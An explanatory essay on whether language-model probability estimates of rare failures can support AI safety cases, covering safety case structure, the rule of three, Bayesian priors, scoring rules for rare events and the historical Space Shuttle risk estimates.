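# AI-generated probability estimates for rare failures in safety cases

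## Safety cases and the probabilities they need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear operators, aerospace firms and carmakers have long written them, and developers of advanced AI are beginning to. Many safety cases depend on the probability of a rare failure, a harmful event so improbable that ordinary testing is unlikely to produce it. Engineers have no failures to count, so they have traditionally asked experts to estimate the probability. Researchers now also ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using them either as single forecasters or as simulated panels of experts. Whether anyone can rely on these estimates depends first on their purpose in the safety case.

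In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Healthcare and high-rise building safety later adopted the method. Interest in safety cases for AI dates from 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety frameworks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI went further in one respect by saying it wants structured safety documentation before any of its most advanced models continues reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can easily match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power while each new level of capability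 brings new complexity.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has a top claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim that deploying a certain AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" and "does not pose unacceptable risk" as the same thing. A developer who makes such a claim admits some risk, so someone has to decide how much is unacceptable.

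Two sub-claims support the top claim in this example. One is that the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even with its safeguards removed. The other is that it poses no risk of novel kinds of attack. The sub-claims rest on evidence, such as the model's results on a set of hacking tasks, and on reasoning that connects the evidence to them. Barrett and colleagues call this an inability argument, because it relies on the system being unable to do the harm. Developers of more capable systems will need to argue instead that outside controls prevent the system from doing harm, or that it can be trusted not to.

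A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a step of the case. For example, the testers may have prompted the model so poorly that a skilled criminal would get more out of it, or the hacking tasks may bear little resemblance to a real attack. The developer can answer a defeater by gathering more evidence or by changing the system or the case. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to help search for defeaters because developers have blind spots about their own products. OpenAI's guidelines include a version of this search, which the journalist 卜 described in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. To write a dissent report, a second staff member looks for holes in the safety case and assesses the risk independently. The training team must reply, then senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

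Specialists in older industries doubt that AI developers have borrowed the method properly. Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases begin once the system exists, whereas an established safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because its test flights succeeded. They also criticize the cyber example for supporting the sub-claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, with no argument connecting the two. If that sub-claim were given a probability, a reviewer would have no reasoning to check behind it.

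### The chance of failure and the confidence in the argument

A safety case can put numbers on both the probability that the system fails and the confidence that the argument about the system is right. Readers easily confuse the two.

Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and one in twenty of her past sunny forecasts was wrong. If her record is a fair guide to the future, a listener should be 95% confident in the forecast. That 95% describes her method and track record rather than the weather she predicts. The distinction also holds when the forecast is itself a probability. If she announces a 10% chance of rain, the listener can still ask how far to trust that 10%.

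In their notation, the belief that a deployed system will be safe is a function of both quantities:

P(deployed system is safe) = f(P_c, P_conf)

Here P_c is the probability of safety stated in the claim, and P_conf is the confidence in the supporting argument. A developer can trade one for the other. It can claim that the system poses no cyber risk, which sets P_c to 1 but is hard to argue for. It can instead claim that the probability of damage above some number of billions of dollars is no more than some percentage, which is a weaker claim but may justify more confidence. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose assurance method Barrett and colleagues apply, recommend that a developer who wants to establish a particular probability state it in the claim and justify it there explicitly.

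The difference between the probability of a failure and confidence in the argument about it matters a great deal when the failure is rare. Suppose a safety case claims that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000, and reviewers have 95% confidence in the argument for that claim. The other 5% is the chance that the argument does not support the bound, not the chance of a catastrophe. If the argument does not support it, the reviewers have no bound at all. Because 5% is 500 times as large as 1 in 10,000, the doubt about the argument may well matter more than the claimed risk. Language models can estimate either number, and an estimate is of little use unless the reader knows which one the model was asked for.

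### Judged and measured estimates

A judged estimate is a probability that a person or a language model states after weighing evidence, while a measured estimate is one computed from the system's observed or sampled behaviour.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives a clear example of estimates based on judgement. At default settings, the models' mean estimate of existential risk from AI was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts do not agree this closely. The models' agreement is not evidence that they are right. They might agree only because they learned from much the same text, and there is no record of past extinctions by AI to check their answers against.

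By contrast, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) derives its estimates from measurements. It first estimates the probability of a harmful output for each query in a sample. It then applies extreme value statistics, which fit the largest observed values to estimate the chance of still larger ones. This gives a forecast of how likely the worst of many future queries is to produce a harmful output.

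The survey of existential risk uses AI models as estimators, whereas the work on output distributions assesses a model and derives the probability from its behaviour rather than from its statements about itself. If a developer asks a model how likely it is to fail, the answer is a judged estimate, even though the system under assessment produced it. Using one model in both roles adds a danger, because a single flaw could distort both its behaviour and its estimates of how likely it is to fail.

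In practice, judgement and measurement depend on each other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, sorts the data for AI risk models into experiments, historical records and expert judgement. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, can indicate that a model has a dangerous capability but not how often using that capability would lead to harm. Incident records have gaps and seldom include what part AI played. Experts struggle to give an informed judgement without data.

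The base rate is how often an event occurs in a relevant class of cases, before considering the details of the present case. An example is the share of past software releases that caused a serious outage. The tail is the extreme, improbable part of a probability distribution. For an AI agent, it contains the few tasks among many millions that end in disaster. Tail neglect means leaving out such outcomes or giving them too little weight. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) finds that the common practice of scoring forecasts at a single threshold misses errors in the upper tail entirely.

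A forecaster is well calibrated if events occur about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability should happen. Nobody can check this directly for a risk of one in a billion, so Lorenz and Fritz (2026) test calibration in *Scalable Delphi* on similar quantities whose true values they can observe. It remains unclear how far a good result on those quantities applies to the rare event itself.

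### Targets in other industries

Aviation has the best-known numerical target. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, pairs the severity of each failure condition with an average probability per flight hour.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
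| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts a billion flight hours to 114,155 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

British regulators derived the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours in the 1960s, while certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred distinct ways to fail catastrophically through its systems, and divided the rate equally among them. The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not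 to the whole aircraft.

A low enough probability estimate does not secure FAA approval by itself. The FAA also requires that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe, and it does not accept the calculation alone if experience indicates that the failure can happen. In some cases it does not use probabilities at all. It does not consider numerical assessment of flight crew errors feasible, and for certain evacuation equipment it asks for particular design features instead, because too many factors affect how an evacuation unfolds. These exceptions are relevant to AI because an agent that interprets instructions and acts on them in varied surroundings is more like a crew member than a hydraulic pump.

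Other industries define their targets differently. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death or to their risk of fatal cancer.

Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that frontier AI, the field's name for the most capable general-purpose systems, has no equivalent of ISO 26262 for vehicle electronics or DO-178C for aircraft software. These standards set how much assurance work each level of risk requires. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still found no consensus on what good AI risk modelling involves. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, specifies a size of harm (more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but no acceptable probability for it.

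Developers have not filled the gap themselves. Every company assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found quantitative thresholds missing from some of the newer frameworks. Most companies set capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before extra precautions apply. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes thresholds for risk itself as more principled but harder to work with. A company that commits to a maximum probability of disaster must then estimate that probability.

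### An agent that does a million tasks a year

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Suppose one agent does a million tasks a year, and its developer claims in a safety case that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. These figures are illustrative, and no regulator has set them.

Let p be the probability that any one task ends in catastrophe. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

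1 − (1 − p)^1,000,000 ≈ 1,000,000 × p

The approximation is very close when p is this small. To keep the yearly chance below 1 in 10,000, p must be below 1 in 10,000 divided by one million, which is 1 in 10 billion. At a million tasks a year, the agent would need 10,000 years to complete 10 billion tasks.

A chance of 1 in 10 billion per task is strict enough even if failures are not independent, because the yearly chance of a failure can never exceed the sum of the chances for the separate tasks. It may be stricter than necessary if failures come in bursts. For example, if an attacker who finds a weakness always exploits it on a hundred tasks in a row, the same number of failures falls into fewer years, and an average chance of 1 in 100 million per task would be enough. To rely on that looser figure, the developer would need evidence that failures cluster in this way.

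The target is demanding even by aviation standards. If each task takes six minutes, the agent works 100,000 hours a year, and 1 in 10 billion per task becomes 1 in a billion per hour. This equals the aviation figure, but here it has to cover every kind of catastrophe together. A developer who identified a hundred routes to catastrophe and divided the allowance equally among them, as the British regulators did, would have to show that each had a probability below 1 in a trillion per task.

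### Why developers want estimates from language models

Murray and colleagues argue that a numerical estimate lets regulators and developers compare a risk with a threshold or with better-studied risks elsewhere, and that later events can prove the estimate wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its makers know the model needs fixing. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

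The established way to get such numbers without direct data is to ask experts for them, a procedure called elicitation. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, each expert independently gives an estimate and written reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their figures over further rounds. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. In NUREG-1150, an American study of five nuclear plants, several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities. Few organisations can afford a study of that size, and in a fast-moving field the estimates may be out of date by the time they are finished.

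Money would not entirely solve the problem either, because few people know both AI and the particular danger in question, such as cyberattack or biological weapons. Murray and colleagues turned to language models for this reason, but required that the models' answers first be compared with those of human experts. A language model can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon. An analyst can also repeat the exercise when new evidence arrives, or remove one piece of evidence to see how much the estimate depended on it, which is rarely affordable with a human panel. Barrett and colleagues value this repeatability because an outside reviewer can rerun the procedure and check whether it reproduces the developer's figure.

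A procedure can give the same wrong answer every time. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that language models may produce confident estimates with little basis, and that developers do not explicitly train the models to reason about probability. They regard the reliability of the estimates as an empirical question.

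## How much evidence a very small probability requires

The most direct evidence that a failure is rare is a long run of tests in which it never happens. Simple arithmetic turns the length of the run into an upper limit on the failure rate. The same arithmetic shows how many forecasts someone would have to check before trusting a person or a language model that puts a risk at 1 in 1,000.

### The rule of three

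Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, whatever happened on the other tests. The chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. When p is high, a clean run is unlikely, so seeing one counts against high values of p. Statisticians conventionally rule out every value that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The limit is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

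p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If one of the n tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

If the agent that does a million tasks a year completes 30,000 tests without a failure, its developer can put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000 per task, which still allows about 100 failures a year. Meeting the example's target of 1 in 10 billion per task requires about 30 billion failure-free tests. At six minutes each, these would take one agent about 340,000 years, or 10,000 copies about 34 years. Sampling methods that steer towards failures need fewer trials but depend on further assumptions.

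In the classical sense, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would have had at most a 5% chance, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. To claim that, an assessor must also state what they believed about the rate before the tests.

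### What the rule assumes

The derivation treats the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, drop that assumption with a model that has two parameters: the failure rate x, and the probability λ that one failure follows another. The chance of n clean tests in a row becomes

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1)

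Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and λ is 0.99, so that failures come in runs of about a hundred. The formula then gives a 74% chance that 30,000 consecutive tests all succeed. If failures were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 10 trillion. A developer who applied the rule of three to those 30,000 successes would put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000, when it is ten times that. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. They ask the assessor to state how likely dependence is, then work out the least favourable result consistent with that probability.

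The tests must also resemble real use. Bishop and Povyakalo note in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that testers should try each class of demand in proportion to how often it occurs, and that actual use often differs from the mix they tested. If one real task in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the tests, and the agent fails a tenth of those, its failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000 however many tests it passes. Attackers make this worse because they look for the inputs that testers left out.

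A third assumption is that the system stays the same. Zhao and colleagues point out that carmakers update their vehicles during road testing, and that a redesign after a serious failure could make the earlier data obsolete. A developer who retrains a language model has the same problem.

Finally, testers must recognise a failure when it happens. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can either intervene or let a self-driving car proceed. If the monitor makes the car brake and the outcome is safe, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to tell whether braking was necessary. Many logs also record that the monitor erred, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Such logs can support dangerously optimistic claims even when an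 assessor tries to use them cautiously.

### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 remain the standard statement of the problem. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so the expected wait for a failure when testing one copy is 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but these systems usually cost too much to test more than ten.

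They then examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. The fitted trend reached the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently, and the system runs once a second, its chance of failure is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without independence, that chance could be as high as about 1 in 100. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. The same doubt applies when one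 language model checks another's work, since both may have learned the same mistakes.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that seldom have to act. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same mission target falls to 16 days. This exception is little help for an agent that does a million tasks a year, each taking minutes.

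Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts with no useful belief, the chance of surviving a further time t after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a system with a clean record has only even odds of running for as long again without a failure. By the same formula, an agent that has completed 30,000 tasks without a failure has even odds of failing within its next 30,000, or about 11 days of work. Its chance of getting through a year without a failure is 3%.

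Fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of a command-and-control system, total testing time grew twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

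A developer's good record is not enough evidence either. If a development method has met its reliability target n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next product misses its target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that someone could tell that the first ten products met theirs.

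*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest safety level while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Adding prior belief to clean operation

Before testing a system, engineers usually know how they designed it and what they have verified. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over failure rates that describes belief before testing. Littlewood and Strigini warned that claims of very high reliability would depend heavily on the prior. To claim a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, an observer must essentially have believed that figure before the test.

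Conservative Bayesian inference makes that dependence explicit. Few assessors can justify a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. With this method, they need to give only a partial statement, such as "90% confident that the rate is below this goal". Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, so the method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the safety claim after testing and reports that level of confidence.

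Zhao and colleagues give an example from self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car does no worse requires 275 million miles without a fatality. In the example, the maker aimed for a car 100 times safer and, before any road testing, is 90% confident of having built one. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the maker's goal, the highest fatal accident rate that still meets it, and 10% just above the human rate, where a car worse than human drivers is hardest to detect.

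The odds that the car meets the goal therefore start at 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so testing has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Clean miles are slightly more likely at the lower rate, and n of them multiply the odds by e^(n(p − ε)), where p is the human rate and ε is the goal. Hence

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 0.747 / 0.0000000108 ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of the classical requirement. If the maker starts with only 10% confidence, the odds must rise by a factor of 171, and the requirement becomes 476 million miles. Starting from even odds gives nearly the same number as the rule of three.

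The saving comes entirely from the prior. If the agent's developer has the same 90% confidence in a goal of 1 failure in a trillion tasks, which is 100 times stricter than the target, the requirement falls from 30 billion clean tasks to about 7.5 billion. If the developer can run only 30,000 tasks, a clean result multiplies the odds that the agent meets the goal by 1.000003, so the developer would have to be practically 95% confident before testing to be 95% confident afterward. Testing also can't support a bound tighter than the goal in the prior, because the assessor never claimed anything about lower rates.

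Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a prior could be justified for simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) starts from the probability that a piece of software contains no dangerous fault at all. If that probability is 50%, software that has run for a year without failure has more than an 80% chance of running for another, even on the least favourable assumption about how often faulty software fails. If the starting probability is 90%, the chance is above 95%.

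The least favourable prior assumes that faulty software fails so rarely that no failure would have been seen yet. A prior that assumes faulty software fails almost every time is more pessimistic about the faulty software, but it leads to a more favourable conclusion, because a single successful test would then almost prove that the software is perfect.

These results suit gradual deployment. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which an operator keeps exposure small at first and expands it as the record of clean operation grows. But a very strict target still requires a great deal of evidence. Under Strigini and Povyakalo's formula, a developer who begins 90% sure that the software is free of dangerous faults needs about 400 million clean tasks, or 400 years of the agent's work, to bring the next year's risk down to 1 in 10,000. That starting confidence is more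 plausible for a short program that caps an agent's payments than for the language model behind the agent.

Cautious assumptions also increase the evidence needed at moderate reliability. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako and Muhammad consider a claim of about 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, the claim requires 4,602 demands without failure. Conservative priors consistent with the uniform one raise that number to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on which parts of the uniform prior the assessor specifies. They concede that claims of ultra-high reliability will still require prior statements that strongly influence the answer.

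The prior confidence in a low failure rate is usually an expert's judgment. Strigini and Povyakalo note that experts judge probabilities well mainly where they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A software expert sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates. If a language model supplies the prior instead, nobody can check a statement such as "90% confident that the rate is below 1 in a trillion" against the true rate.

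### Reliability models for language models

Researchers have begun to apply this tradition to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, for a stated mix of tasks. Its method, HIP-LLM, groups tasks into domains such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into related subdomains, so that results in one subdomain inform the estimates for the others in that domain. The method uses a range of priors supplied by the analyst and therefore produces a range of reliability estimates.

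They tried it on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. The models' expected chance of succeeding on the next task was about 80% to 87%. At 87%, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 25%. The expected success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. GPT-4o scored 91% on one reading benchmark and 55% on the other, so raising the harder one's weight from 10% to 90% lowers the model's expected success rate from 87% to 59%.

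The failures that HIP-LLM measures are wrong answers on benchmarks, which are common enough to count, not catastrophes. HIP-LLM improves on a bare benchmark score by making the mix of tasks and the prior explicit, but it cannot provide evidence about failures that no test has produced. It also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents that carry memory between tasks or act through tools, and developers need small failure probabilities most for these systems.

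### How many questions it takes to check a forecaster

A language model's probability estimates can be tested against outcomes. Suppose a model has answered many questions with "1 in 1,000", and a reviewer waits to see which of the events happen to check whether that figure is too low. If none happen, then by the rule of three the reviewer needs about 3,000 resolved questions to conclude with 95% confidence that the true frequency is below 1 in 1,000.

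The minimum of 3,000 questions is enough only if none of the events happens, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually fail that test. If the events happen once in 1,000 times, 3,000 questions should produce three of them, and the chance of none is only 5%. A more realistic test uses 6,000 questions and allows for the expected six events. If six occur, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is just under 1 in 500, so the reviewer can rule out that the estimate is too low by more than a factor of about two. Large errors show up with fewer questions. If events that a model calls 1 in 1,000 actually happen once in 100 times, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one within 300 questions.

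The questions must also be independent. A hundred questions about the same company or the same war may all depend on one development, in which case they count as far fewer than a hundred. Checking stated probabilities of 1 in 10 billion takes at least 30 billion questions, which is as many as the failure-free tests that the estimate was supposed to replace.

An estimator's good record on more common events is limited evidence that it is accurate on very rare ones. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to believe that a reliability model that is accurate for moderate failure probabilities stays accurate for extremely small ones. A model that appears less accurate in the moderate range might even be more accurate in the extreme range, and nobody could find out with an experiment of feasible length. Their argument concerned statistical models of software, but it applies to any estimator that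 people can check only on events common enough to observe.

### Why the Brier score misses small probabilities

Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

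(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the forecast, so misstating the probability adds a penalty of (p − q)². This penalty is smallest when p equals q, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. But the penalty depends on the absolute difference between the two numbers, which is usually tiny for rare events.

If an event has a true probability of 1 in 10,000, a forecast of 1 in a million is too low by a factor of 100, yet it raises the expected Brier score (where lower is better) by only about 0.00000001. Forecasting 51% for an event with a true probability of 50% raises it by 0.0001, which is 10,000 times as much.

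The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Its expected cost for a misstatement is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for the same hundredfold understatement is about 0.00036. This is nearly 40,000 times the Brier figure and more than the logarithmic penalty for stating 51% when the true probability is 50%. The logarithmic score is therefore far more sensitive to such errors. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who states zero for an event that then happens.

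But these are averages over very many questions. If the event never occurs in a set of questions, the forecaster who said 1 in a million scores slightly better under both rules than the one who correctly said 1 in 10,000. With 3,000 independent questions, there is a 74% chance that none of the events happens and the less accurate forecaster scores better. Changing the scoring rule does not reduce the number of outcomes needed to expose the error.

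The logarithmic score also penalizes overstating a small risk more than understating it by the same factor, while most safety assessors would want the reverse. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a forecast of 1 in 100 has an expected penalty of 0.0095, which is 26 times the penalty for a forecast of 1 in 1,000,000.

### Scores built for rare events

A different kind of check is possible when someone already knows the true probability, for example from a vast number of trials or an exact calculation. The reviewer can then compare the estimate with that probability directly, without waiting for single events. The Itakura–Saito loss does this using only the ratio between them:

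q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

The loss is 94 for an estimate 100 times too low and 3.6 for one 100 times too high, whether the true probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. It therefore mainly penalizes false reassurance. But an estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, which happens in practice because a sampling method that finds no failures returns zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that Wu and Hilton, who had used the loss on language models, avoided this problem by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them. The adjustment required the true probabilities, which a developer would not have in deployment.

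Parulekar and Liu propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss instead. It adds up the error over every probability t between the truth q and the estimate p:

B(q, p) = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The factor (t + ε)^(−α) gives more weight to errors at probabilities near zero, and α sets how steeply that weight rises. At α = 1.5, the loss penalises understating and overstating by the same factor about equally, and a higher α penalises understatement more. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.

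The formula also shows how much less the older scores penalise errors on rarer events. With ε at zero, the loss for a given relative error is proportional to q^(2 − α). Setting α = 0 gives squared error, the basis of the Brier score, so the same relative error counts a hundredth as much when the event is ten times rarer. The logarithmic score behaves like α = 1 for small probabilities, so the error counts a tenth as much. At α = 2 the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, and the penalty no longer depends on how rare the event is. For other values of α, Parulekar and Liu multiply each result by q^(α − 2) to remove this dependence. An optional setting, γ, gives the rarest events extra weight.

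The figures below assume a true probability of 1 in 10,000. The last row uses α = 1.5, includes the correction for rarity, and sets ε to 1 in 100 million.

| Score | Estimate of 1 in a million | Estimate of 1 in 100 | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Logarithmic | 0.00036 | 0.0095 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 94 | 3.6 | Infinite |
| Shifted-Power Bregman | 16 | 16 | 196 |

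Scores can be compared only within a row, because each score has its own scale. The Brier row shows that an estimator that always answered "zero" would incur almost no penalty on rare events.

The choice of α can decide which estimator scores best. Parulekar and Liu compared two ways of estimating how often small language models produce a particular rare word or word fragment. Their own method generally did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, but the other, which tended to overestimate, could do better when underestimates were penalized much more. A reviewer should therefore set the penalties before seeing the results, based on the consequences of each kind of error in the safety case.

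All of these scores apply to events that either happen or do not, while other rules score forecasts over a range of outcomes, such as the size of a loss. The two loss functions for rare events also require a true probability for comparison, so a reviewer can use them to test a language model on rates that someone has measured, but not on the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

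## How past human estimates of rare failures turned out

Developers who do not ask a language model for the probability of a rare failure will usually ask people, so the model should be judged against how well people have done. Estimates of small probabilities have rarely been recorded and then followed by enough flights, reactor-years or resolved questions to check them. The Space Shuttle and nuclear power are two well-documented engineering cases, and a 2022 forecasting tournament provides some evidence about events beyond engineering.

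### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

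NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia. The table compares that record with the range of estimates Feynman found and with two early analyses, by Wiggins and by Weatherwax. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares those two analyses with later results.

| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Losses to expect in 135 flights |
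|---|---|
| NASA management: 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Wiggins: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Working engineers: about 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Weatherwax: 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
| Actual losses | 2 |

Two losses are enough to discredit management's figure, which implied about a one-in-a-million chance of two or more. We cannot tell from them whether the engineers' estimate or Weatherwax's was more accurate. If the risk had been constant, the record would be compatible with any rate between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 19.

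One of the better estimates came from counting past failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, looked up nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

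Estimates for the main engines disagreed just as widely. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000 and NASA management at 1 in 100,000, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Neither accident began in a main engine, but this does little to show which estimate was right, because even at 1 in 300 the most likely result of 135 flights is no engine disaster.

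Feynman also described how managers came to treat warnings as reassurance. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in an experiment. But the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. The 24 Shuttle flights before Challenger was lost were also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss show only that the risk per flight is probably below about 1 in 8.

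*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a later NASA study, applied a risk model built on 30 years of operations to the Shuttle as it stood at earlier dates. The estimated risk for the first flight was about 1 in 12. It hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main causes, and it dropped substantially only after the accidents had revealed them. The estimate also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, because more debris struck the orbiter.

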